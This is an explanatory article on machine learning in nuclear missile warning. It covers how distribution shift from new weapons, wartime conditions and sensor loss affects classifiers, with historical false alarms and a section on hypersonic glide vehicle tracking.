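# AI missile warning under new weapons and wartime sensor loss: the problem of distribution shift

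## How missile warning works and where AI is used

Missile warning means detecting missiles in flight and giving the people who must respond an assessment of what the missiles are and where they are heading. The United States and the Soviet Union built their networks during the Cold War so that leaders would learn of a nuclear attack before it landed. Computers have done part of the work since the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE combined data from hundreds of radars to follow Soviet bombers (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, 2023). Some newer warning software uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out every rule. The program depends on those examples, but nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, and a real one might also involve unfamiliar weapons and broken sensors.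 Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

### One launch, from plume to conference

Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from a silo in Eurasia toward North America, over the Arctic. Its booster gives off intense heat and light, which infrared sensors on satellites detect against the background of the Earth. The United States has used such satellites since 1970, starting with the Defense Support Program. Its main system now is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), with six satellites launched since 2011 and sensors on four others, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*, which summarises a report by Congress's auditors. The six orbit about 22,000 miles up, where each keeps one region in constant view. The Pentagon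 is adding hundreds more satellites in low orbit. Each of these can view a given patch of ground for only about ten minutes, so tracking a missile can require a handover from one satellite to the next.

A hot spot in a single image is weak evidence of a missile, so software compares successive images and joins the detections that could belong to one moving object into a track. From the track, it estimates the object's speed, heading and altitude. In the American system, human operators then decide whether the object is a missile and, if so, what kind. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes the operations floor at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado at the first alert, as tracks fill the screens and timelines shrink from minutes to seconds.

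When the engines stop, the plume disappears, and these satellites can no longer measure most of what they could before. A ballistic missile then coasts under gravity, so its speed and direction at burnout largely determine where it will land. The first impact prediction is imprecise because a small error in the estimated burnout speed becomes a large error in the predicted impact point over thousands of kilometres.

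Radar makes the estimate of a missile's path more precise. It sends out radio pulses and times the echo, which gives a position whether or not an engine is burning. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of American nuclear command systems, lists the main sites. Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain have overlapping coverage of the polar routes. Cape Cod and Beale in California face the oceans, where submarines might launch missiles, and Cavalier in North Dakota faces north over the Arctic. None of these radars can detect an object below its horizon, so radar confirmation has to wait until the missile has climbed and come closer.

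The evidence then goes to a series of conferences held over secure lines. In the first, participants weigh the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, and a final conference oversees the transmission of any order. An alarm can stop at any of these steps. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace warning. Hays notes that the warning reached a threat assessment conference and went no further.

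How long does all this take? Hays puts the total warning at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. He does not divide the time by stage. Flight mechanics allow a rough division for an ICBM that takes half an hour:

| Stage | Approximate time after launch |
|---|---|
| Infrared detection, first track and classification | Within the 3 to 5 minutes of engine burn |
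| First impact prediction | Around burnout |
| Radar confirmation and better impact prediction | From about 10 to 15 minutes |
| Conferences, decision and transmission of orders | Whatever remains, perhaps 15 minutes |

These times are estimates based on the physics of the flight, and the actual times depend on the launch point, the route and the radar. If a submarine launched a missile from close to the coast, every stage in the table could happen in less time than the ICBM takes to come into the radar's view.

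### False alarms, missed attacks and a second kind of sensor

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed attack). For any one sensor, requiring stronger evidence before operators report an attack reduces false alarms but raises the risk of missing a real one.

The traditional way to improve that tradeoff is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. Something that causes a misleading bright spot in an infrared image will probably not also produce a radar echo moving at missile speed. As a hypothetical example, if each sensor raises a false alarm in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in one case in a million. But if each sensor misses one real attack in 100, requiring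 both to agree raises the miss rate to nearly two in 100.

The gain depends on the two sensor streams being independent. A fault in software that handles both streams could make them agree when there is no attack, and a training tape fed into the wrong system is an error unrelated to the physics of either sensor. The practice also assumes that both sensors still work. Hays allows that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president, so confirmation by a second sensor is not a strict requirement at every step. It matters more for what happens after the president is awake.

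### What a classifier does, and what it can learn from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To train one for missile warning, engineers collect past tracks, label each as a missile or a false track, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well. The trained program gives each new track a score, such as 0.99 for "missile". If the score is above a threshold that people have chosen, the system issues an alert. Otherwise, it dismisses the track.

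It is tempting to read 0.99 as a 99 per cent chance that a missile is in the air. That reading holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, and calibration depends on the mix of events. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official Space Force account, gives the American mix: more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and some 1,200 false ones for every real one. (These are false tracks that operators have to sort through. Very few become alarms that reach a commander.) Bayes' rule connects the mix with the evidence:

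odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,200, a track needs a ratio of 1,200 to reach an even chance of being real. If engineers had trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, a score of 0.99 would correspond to a ratio of 99, and the chance of a real missile in the operational stream would be about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct for this when they know the proportion of real tracks in the stream, but they would not know it in the first minutes of a war.

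The same figures imply only about five real events a month, if both averages describe the same stream, so real examples are scarce. Among other possible training data, test flights are closest in hardware because they use the actual missiles, but they tend to leave from known ranges and mostly one at a time. Space launches provide plenty of large boosters, but they fly to orbit, on a different path from an ICBM's. Regional wars provide missiles fired in combat and in volleys. Reporting collected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Delta 4* describes how American warning crews worked during Iran's first attack on Israel in 2024 and refined their training, processes and equipment before the second. But those missiles had shorter ranges than ICBMs, and nobody was trying to blind American sensors on a large scale at the same time. Simulation can in principle fill any gap, but it relies on its designers'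 assumptions.

### Machine learning in the American chain

The best-documented project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It began as the winning entry in an internal Space Force competition and had a budget of $5.4 million. The algorithms assess dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to separate real events from false ones as the data arrive. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman claims a 70 per cent reduction on its undated *Ground Systems* page and says the data came from SBIRS archives.

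An 80 per cent cut in false tracks would save a lot of labour but still leave people about 240 to review for each real track. The claim that the software lost no real tracks is more important, but its strength depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not say. If the study had the same mix as the operational stream, about 80 were real. Zero misses in 80 trials is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to nearly 4 per cent. The study may well have included far more real events, but either way it tested the software on the kinds of event already in the archive.

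It is also somewhat unclear what the software does with a track it scores as false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, which suggests that the software filters them out. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, told C4ISRNET that the system would show a doubtful track to the operator with a warning that it does not look like a real missile. An operator could overrule a mistaken warning, though a tired one may not, but would never get to review a real missile that the software had filtered out. Stengel also said that developers have to add new weapons to the training scenarios as countries bring them out, so the software can be trained on a weapon only after someone knows about it.

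Northrop's SBIRS software was due for operational acceptance by the end of the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (March 2025). Reim repeated the plan in the trade press, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, and expected operational use that year. No public announcement that the Space Force has fielded the software has surfaced, and Northrop's own page still calls it a "concept". It is best described as developed but not confirmed as fielded.

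A different product did enter service on 23 September 2025, when the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted new data-processing software under FORGE, a programme that is replacing the ground systems behind the infrared satellites. SciTec (2025), the contractor, says that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that it detects fainter threats sooner and tracks them longer. The official announcements from Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command mention better accuracy and speed but not AI. By the contractor's account, American missile warning already uses machine learning, but there is no public detail about which steps it performs or what data it was trained on.

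This appears to conflict with a widely shared view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published the same month, Shanahan (2025) wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though indirect use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, may define those systems more narrowly than Hays, who counts FORGE among the modernisation programmes for nuclear command. By Hays's definition, nuclear command systems already include machine learning if SciTec's description is accurate. Hays adds that SBIRS has passed a formal certification for nuclear use but many of the newer distributed systems have not, and he leaves open the question of how to certify AI tools that fuse the data.

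The Pentagon has so far only requested the next step, which is software for sensor fusion, or combining data from several sensors into one estimate. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to respond to its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation by 24 September 2026. The inputs would include radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and the output would include alerts with confidence scores. Data should reach the display within 5 seconds of arrival, preferably within 2. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute. It must also give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. The ability to generate or use synthetic data counts in a bidder's favour.

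The Defense Innovation Unit wants the alerts to support three modes: "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". It does not define these terms, but in ordinary usage a person in the loop must act before the process continues, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and an automated workflow proceeds without human action or supervision. Scores matter most in the automated mode, where a score above a threshold can trigger the next step by itself. The unit sets no standard for how closely the scores must match the rate at which alerts prove correct.

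The solicitation covers space and missile threats in general and doesn't mention nuclear warning. The press has read it as a missile-defence project. Army Times, for example, groups it with Northrop's partnership with the AI firm Camgian and BAE's with Scale AI, both aimed at air and missile defence. In missile defence, operators need to know which object to shoot at and when, and seconds count. An error may waste an interceptor or let a missile through. The purpose of nuclear warning is to tell a president whether an attack is under way, and saving 3 seconds out of 15 minutes makes little difference to that. But the two jobs share equipment. The unit that runs the American warning satellites and radars also cues missile defences, according to Space Operations Command, so a tool bought for missile defence could still affect the information that warning crews use.

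### Russia and China

The public record on Russia consists mostly of official statements, military journals and outside analysis. McDonnell and colleagues, researching in 2021 and 2022, found that the Soviet Union and then Russia had studied or used automation in early warning, missile defence and command since early in the nuclear age. They also found that the military had more recently been developing AI for early warning and air and missile defence, partly out of concern that better American weapons would threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Russian military authors insist on keeping humans in the loop for nuclear operations. Doubts remain about Perimetr, a retaliatory system that reportedly allows some automated operation, but it is used to launch a response and is little evidence of how Russian software classifies a track.

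The Chinese record on warning is even thinner. A 2017 national plan calls for AI of all kinds to move quickly into defence innovation, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Neither the plan nor the agreement describes a warning system. McDonnell and colleagues judge the United States far more open about military AI than Russia or China, but even the American record consists only of a percentage in a press release and a contractor's phrase. No figures comparable to the 1,200 false tracks or the 80 per cent are public for Russia or China, so outsiders cannot tell whether their warning centres use trained classifiers or what data any such classifiers were trained on.

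## What distribution shift means for a warning system

Each example that a classifier learns from pairs a sensor reading, x, with the correct answer, y. For a warning system, x might be a track's brightness, speed and altitude, and y might be "ballistic missile", "space launch" or "false track". P(x, y) is how often each combination of reading and answer occurs in the training data, and Q(x, y) is how often it occurs in use. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), which uses the same notation, notes that in use the reading is available at once, but the correct answer comes late or never. In a real nuclear attack, a warning system might get the correct answer only when the warheads landed.

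### Four ways for the data to change

Probability theory gives two ways to break P(x, y) into parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

The joint probability of a sensor reading and an object class can be split into two parts in two ways. The parts are either how common each reading is and how likely each class is given that reading, or how common each class is and how likely each reading is given that class. Researchers classify shifts by which part changes.

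| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Warning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of readings, P(x) | What each reading means, P(y given x) | A familiar ICBM rises from a new site, so satellites view its plume from an unusual angle |
| Prior shift | How common each class is, P(y) | The readings each class produces, P(x given y) | Real missiles become a hundred times more common among the tracks |
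| Concept shift | What a reading means, P(y given x) | The mix of readings, P(x) | A launch from a certain test range used to mean a test and now means an attack |
| New class | The list of possible answers | Possibly nothing | A weapon appears for which the software has no category |

Prior shift is the easiest kind to show with numbers. In the peacetime stream, a track with a likelihood ratio of 1,200 has an even chance of being real, and a classifier calibrated on that stream correctly reports 50 per cent. If war brings one real missile for every 12 false tracks, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99 per cent, but the classifier still reports 50. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical parallel in which the same symptoms make a disease more likely during a pandemic than before it.

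The meaning of the reading changed in that example, so prior shift can look a lot like concept shift. The difference is that under prior shift each class still looks as it did in training, and only the numbers have changed. Under concept shift, the link between class and reading changes too. The medical survey's example is a pattern in chest X-rays that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards. (COVID-19 was also a new class, so the example arguably fits two rows of the table.)

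The terms in the table are not as settled as they look. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. Their own definitions depend on the direction of causation. They allow covariate shift only where the inputs determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift only where the class determines the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A missile causes its plume, so under their definitions missile warning can never have covariate shift, and the ICBM with the unusual viewing angle would count as concept shift. Later work such as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift without that restriction, though it calls the difference from prior shift subtle. The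 looser definition is more useful for missile warning because it distinguishes a familiar missile that looks unusual from a familiar reading that now means something else.

Some researchers call the appearance of new classes "semantic shift". *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that unseen classes are generally harder to detect when they have more in common with the training classes. A new missile that flies much like an old one would therefore be hard to detect as new.

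A single attack could involve all four kinds of shift. Suppose a country opens a war by firing a new kind of weapon and many older missiles, some from roads where nobody has recorded a launch and some from its test range. The weapon is a new class, the surge in real missiles is prior shift, the roadside launches are covariate shift, and the launches from the range are concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both parts of the formula change at once, because they are rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They trace shift mainly to biased collection of training data and to changing environments, as when an opponent adapts, and missile warning has both problems.

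### A forced choice

Many classifiers convert raw scores into percentages with a function called softmax. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives a track raw scores of 2 for ballistic missile, 6 for space launch and 1 for false track. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.4, 403.4 and 2.7, and then divides each result by their total, 413.5. The output is 1.8 per cent for ballistic missile, 97.6 per cent for space launch and 0.7 per cent for false track.

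Suppose the object is a new weapon that belongs to none of the three categories. If the raw scores are the same, the output is still 97.6 per cent for space launch, because the percentages must add up to 100 across the three categories. Softmax also uses only the gaps between scores, so scores of −8, −4 and −9 produce exactly the same percentages, even though such low scores might be a sign that no category fits well. The 97.6 per cent therefore means only that "space launch" fits far better than the other two categories, which can be true even when it fits poorly.

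An operator who trusted that figure would dismiss an attack. If the second category were "ballistic missile", the same arithmetic could produce a confident false alarm from a harmless unknown object. Engineers could add a fourth category called "other", but they would need to train it on examples that resemble a weapon nobody has recorded. They can also add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that has problems too.

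### How far the error can rise

How much worse can a classifier get when the data change? Learning theory has a standard answer, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers with two categories. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + ½ × distance between the domains + λ

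The distance measures how different the two sets of readings are, as far as the type of model in use can detect. To estimate it, engineers can train a second classifier to tell training readings from new ones. The better it does, the larger the estimated distance. They need readings from both domains but no correct answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve on the two domains. If the training-domain error is 1 per cent, half the distance is 4 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the error in the new domain is at most 7 per cent. The actual error may well be lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

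Calculating λ requires counting a model's mistakes in the new domain, which is impossible without the correct answers. Collecting more unlabelled readings doesn't help, because two domains can have identical readings but different correct answers, and no amount of such data can distinguish them (Tasche, 2023). If a radar recorded a thousand identical tracks, for example, all of them could be research rockets or all of them could be missiles.

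Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on cases where λ is small. That is reasonable for one of their examples, applying a spam filter to a new user's email, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is harder to justify for missile warning, where an opponent may have designed a weapon to be unlike anything in the archive.

A milder assumption, covariate shift together with a small distance between the domains, is not enough, whatever the learning algorithm. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one of their counterexamples, adapted here to missile warning, each track is a single measurement along a line. The training tracks sit at odd-numbered positions and are all harmless, while the wartime tracks sit at the even-numbered positions between them and are all missiles. Each position has one fixed answer, so this is covariate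 shift. If the positions are close enough together, the two sets of readings are almost indistinguishable to a model that can only draw a cut-off somewhere on the line. The best such model for the training data labels everything harmless, so it makes no mistakes in training but misses every missile in wartime.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a more basic problem in the older theory. If a new reading lies outside anything the training distribution can produce, the training data place no constraint on what it would have meant before, so the amount of concept shift there is undefined. Chen and Xia get around this by pairing new readings mainly with nearby training readings and comparing the answers to derive a ceiling on the error, which engineers can estimate from samples. In one test, they trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and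 used it to predict a temperature property of 120 others. The estimated ceilings followed the actual errors closely, and concept shift was the main cause of failure. The method needs correct answers from both domains, so a warning agency could apply it to a new weapon after recording several test flights, but not to a weapon it had never observed.

A new class also sets a minimum for λ. A model with no category for an object misclassifies every such object, so if 20 per cent of wartime tracks belong to a new class, λ is at least 20 per cent. The proof of the bound also holds for more than two categories. Estimating the distance requires wartime readings, which are not available before a war. The bound also covers only the average error. A model that was right about 1,200 false tracks and wrong about the one real missile would have an error of less than 0.1 per cent.

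### Three alarms

Three past missile-warning incidents can illustrate the definitions, although none is known to have involved a system that learned from data. Engineers wrote the rules for early systems by hand, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based systems often do poorly in novel situations too. For these incidents, P can stand for the conditions the designers had in mind.

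On 5 October 1960, the moon rose over the horizon of the new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland (now Pituffik), and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The site had begun initial operation only days before, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study of the radar network. Staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. Under the original requirement, the design had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon.

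The designers expected echoes from objects up to about 2,500 nautical miles away, which would return within about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, but according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, it looked exactly like the echo of a much nearer missile. This is probably because a radar times each echo from its most recent pulse, so a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one.

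The moon was a new class of object, and the software put it in the nearest category it had. One could also call this concept shift if the only categories were "missile" and "not a missile", since a strong echo no longer reliably meant a missile. The radar did collect data that could separate the moon from a missile, because it swept two flat beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and recorded when an object crossed each one. The moon took 20 minutes to get from the lower beam to the upper. At the radar's full range, the beams are about 280 kilometres apart in height, which an ICBM could climb in two or three minutes. But the system's minimum warning time was 15 minutes, so a crew that waited for the second crossing could have waited too long.

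Later accounts of the incident include dramatic details that Ray's does not. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 per cent, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of inbound missiles.

Engineers then kept echoes from the moon from reaching the computer. Next, passing vehicles and maintenance equipment set off false reports. Later, satellites and their debris triggered alarms in both beams at Thule and at Clear in Alaska. The engineers solved each problem only after it had caused false alarms, and each fix dealt with that particular cause.

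In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBMs. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, although Horowitz and colleagues report that he later recalled the system giving the strike its "highest" confidence. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) attributes the alarm to unusual sunlight passing through clouds and notes that the system was new and relatively untested. Because it was new, it had recorded few combinations of season, cloud and viewing angle, so its designers had little evidence of how bright a scene without missiles could look.

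Any launch detector has to allow for an empty scene, so an empty scene isn't a new class. If the data still contained some difference between sunlit cloud and a rocket plume, this was covariate shift, meaning that the reading was unfamiliar but its correct answer had not changed. More examples of sunlit cloud could correct that. If the software had reduced both to the same bright spot, one input had two meanings, and this was concept shift. Correcting it would take another measurement, such as radar, because no number of examples could tell the two apart.

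The third alarm came from a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists launched from Andøya in northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. By the usual account, its track on Russian radar resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin before officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The rocket was larger and flew higher than the research rockets Norway had launched before. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

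This was covariate shift, because research rockets were a known class but this one was unusually large and flew unusually high. It was also prior shift, because the notice was lost. Suppose the track fitted a submarine missile and a large research rocket equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, so the conclusion depends entirely on how likely each was beforehand. For anyone who had read the notice, a research rocket was far more likely, but the radar crews had not received it and were using the odds for an ordinary day.

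Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI in nuclear decisions. But all three of these alarms happened in peacetime, with undamaged sensors and no new weapon. Even moonrise, a highly regular event, fell outside the design conditions.

### Brittleness and gradual decline

Critics often call AI systems brittle. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) defined a brittle system as one that works well within certain bounds and badly outside them. He argued that neither part of this definition clearly fit deep neural networks, the layered models behind most recent advances in image and speech recognition, because they made too many errors even on familiar data and got worse only gradually on unfamiliar data.

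Lohn compared AI's failure rates with those that industries accept in critical equipment. The best image classifiers of 2020 still failed more than once in 100 uses on ordinary test images, even with five guesses per image. At ten images a second, a classifier would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even the lowest aviation standard he lists, one failure in 1,000 hours. Missile warning involves far fewer cases, so at the 6,500 potential events a month that the Space Force reports, the same standard would allow about one wrong answer in 8,900 events.

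The second half is based on an experiment with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Lohn altered them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, each at ten levels of severity. He then ran five existing networks on the altered images without retraining them. Accuracy usually fell gradually, though some alterations caused much steeper drops than others. Under one kind of blur, it levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area, and a network that was robust to noise might still do badly when brightness changed.

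Lohn also used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3.1 per cent of words wrong on one set of clearly read text, against 5 per cent for human listeners. With real background noise, it got 21.6 per cent wrong, against 11.8 per cent for people. Lohn concluded that the software was less robust than people, but that its performance declined gradually and by a similar amount. He acknowledged that its training data may have included similar noise and accents, in which case some of these tests were not out-of-distribution. He did not test people on the altered photographs, so the comparison with humans is weaker for that test.

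These results apply to the networks of their time, and recent models need separate evidence. For models of any age, a gradual decline in average accuracy can conceal sudden failures in individual cases, which is a problem for missile warning because a crew may have only one track to judge. Each photograph may go from right to wrong at a single level of blur, but because that level varies between photographs, the average over 1,000 of them falls gradually.

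Lohn also mostly leaves out deliberate attacks, reasoning that snow will not change the way it falls in order to interfere with an algorithm. However, an opponent planning a missile attack might well change what the sensors receive.

The results are least relevant to new classes. The altered photographs were all cases of covariate shift, because a blurred dog is still a dog and "dog" is still on the network's list of answers. For an object with no category, accuracy is zero however clear the image, so there is no slope to measure. How much the mistake matters remains open. If the software labels a new manoeuvring weapon "ballistic missile", the alert still goes out, though the predicted impact point may be wrong, whereas the label "false track" may mean no alert.

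## Hypersonic glide vehicles

A hypersonic glide vehicle (HGV) carries a warhead. A rocket boosts it to high speed, and it then glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). China declared its DF-17 operational in October 2019, and Russia put its long-range Avangard on duty that December (Wright and Tracy, *Hypersonic Weapons*, 2023). *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026) cites Pentagon estimates that the DF-17 has a range of 2,000 km and the newer DF-27 a range of up to 8,000 km. Since the mid-2010s, American programmes have concentrated on shorter-range gliders without nuclear warheads.

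Most public analysis of long-range gliders relies on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. Military archives probably also hold recordings of Russian and Chinese glider tests, but far fewer than they hold of ballistic missile launches, which go back to the 1950s. A classifier or tracker for gliders therefore has to learn mostly from simulation.

### A familiar launch and an unfamiliar flight

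*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates the flight of a glider like the HTV-2 to a target 8,100 km from the launch site. The glider launches on a Minotaur IV, a booster derived from an American ICBM.

| Phase | What happens in the simulated flight | What a system built for ballistic missiles would find familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | A large rocket accelerates the vehicle | Nearly everything, since the plume is like an ICBM's |
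| Ballistic | The vehicle coasts above the atmosphere | The coasting, though the path is unusually flat |
| Re-entry and pull-up | The vehicle starts to pull up at 7.1 km/s and levels off | The re-entry, until the vehicle stops falling |
| Glide | The glide starts 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s, and covers 5,000 km | Very little: the object is low, slows steadily, can turn, and is much dimmer than a booster |
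| Dive | The vehicle descends steeply on its target | The fast descent, though not the route that led to it |

Satellites should detect the boost as they would any large launch, so the first alert changes less than the rest of the process. But if the program assumed ballistic flight, its first impact prediction would be somewhat beyond the point where the vehicle meets the atmosphere, perhaps 3,000 km or a little more from the launch site. The real target is about 5,000 km farther. For a launch from Eurasia toward North America, the program might well predict an impact in the Arctic Ocean.

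The boost is therefore at most a covariate shift, a familiar kind of plume on a flatter path. The glide is a new class for any software whose only categories are ballistic missiles, space launches and false tracks. The software can keep the original "missile" label if it follows the object from launch to dive, but if it loses the object after burnout and picks up a faint moving source ten minutes later, it has to classify that source from scratch.

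### What a ground radar can see

The curve of the Earth hides a low target until it is close. For a radar at sea level, the greatest distance along the ground at which a straight line can reach a target at altitude h is:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. The formula gives a ground distance of about 800 km for a weapon at an altitude of 50 km and about 3,400 km for one at 1,000 km, an altitude that ICBM warheads commonly exceed. Dividing this distance by the weapon's ground speed gives the warning time for a target next to the radar.

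| Target | Altitude | Distance when it comes into view | Speed | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider early in its glide | 50 km | 800 km | 6 km/s | 2.2 minutes |
| Glider late in its glide | 37 km | 690 km | 3.5 km/s | 3.3 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 3,400 km | 6 km/s | 9.4 minutes |

A glider sinks as it slows because it needs denser air to hold it up. Its lower altitude shortens the range at which radar can detect it, but its lower speed has a larger effect, so warning time increases slightly.

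A real radar's detection range can be longer or shorter than the straight-line figure. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, which extends their reach. Satellite Observation's *Detecting hypersonics* (2018) gives 700 km for a vehicle at 30 km altitude, while the straight-line formula gives about 620 km. But a large warning radar may not scan down to the horizon. If its lowest beam points 3 degrees above the horizon, a glider at 35 km altitude comes into view only about 410 km away. Wright and Tracy use a range of 400 km or more for gliders at altitudes of 30 to 40 km.

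Radars placed far forward add warning time, but each can track a glider only briefly. A glider that passed directly over a radar in Greenland at an altitude of 50 km and a speed of 6 km/s would cross from one horizon to the other in about four and a half minutes. Low altitude is probably a bigger obstacle to continuous radar tracking than speed, which is the reason Osborn gives. Ballistic warheads are at least as fast, but the same radars can follow them for much longer.

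Gliders weaken dual phenomenology. An ICBM typically appears on radar 10 to 15 minutes after launch. A glider might appear on one forward radar for a few minutes and then on no other until shortly before impact. A fusion model trained on ballistic flights could learn that a real missile appears on radar within 15 minutes, and would then lower its score for a glider that had not appeared by then.

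### Predicting a path that can bend

Trackers predict where an object will be from its present position and velocity. If the object also has a steady sideways acceleration, a, that the tracker ignores, the prediction is wrong after time t by:

error = ½ × a × t²

With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², less than a third of gravity, the error is about 5 km after 60 seconds and 135 km after 300 seconds. By then the glider is also moving sideways at 0.9 km/s, so even if it then flies straight, the error grows by 54 km every minute until the tracker corrects its estimate of the heading.

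Is 3 m/s² realistic? A glider turns as an aeroplane does, by banking so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. If it still holds its height, the relation is:

sideways acceleration = g × (1 − v² ÷ v₀²) × tan(bank angle)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the glider's speed, and v₀ is the speed of a low orbit, about 8 km/s. The bracket appears because a vehicle near orbital speed needs little lift to stay up. At 6 km/s, a bank of about 35 degrees produces the 3 m/s².

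A tracker also has to allow for drag. Tracy and Wright put the HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio at 2.6. At that ratio, drag slows a glider moving at 6 km/s by about 1.7 m/s every second. A tracker that assumed constant speed would place the glider 74 km too far along its path after five minutes, even if the glider never turned.

A glider's position and velocity at burnout, unlike a ballistic missile's, determine only the region it can reach. That region may cover several countries at the start of the glide, and it shrinks as the glider loses speed. So for much of the flight, the system could report an attack without being able to determine whether the target was a capital or a missile field, which is among the first things a president would want to know.

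Turning shortens a glider's range, which narrows the region it can reach. Wright and Tracy calculate that when a shorter-range glider at Mach 10 turns 30 degrees and then back to its original heading, its path shifts about 100 km to one side and its total glide shrinks from 985 km to 565 km. A predictor that accounts for this lost range can rule out many destinations, and it can rule out more after each observed turn.

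#### Several motion models at once

The Kalman filter, the standard tracking tool, repeatedly predicts the target's next position from a model of its motion, then moves that prediction toward the new measurement. The correction is larger when the measurement is precise and the prediction is uncertain. A filter whose model is straight flight falls behind when the target turns. *Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) describes S-shaped and C-shaped glider paths that a single filter cannot follow stably, and proposes combining several motion models with deep learning.

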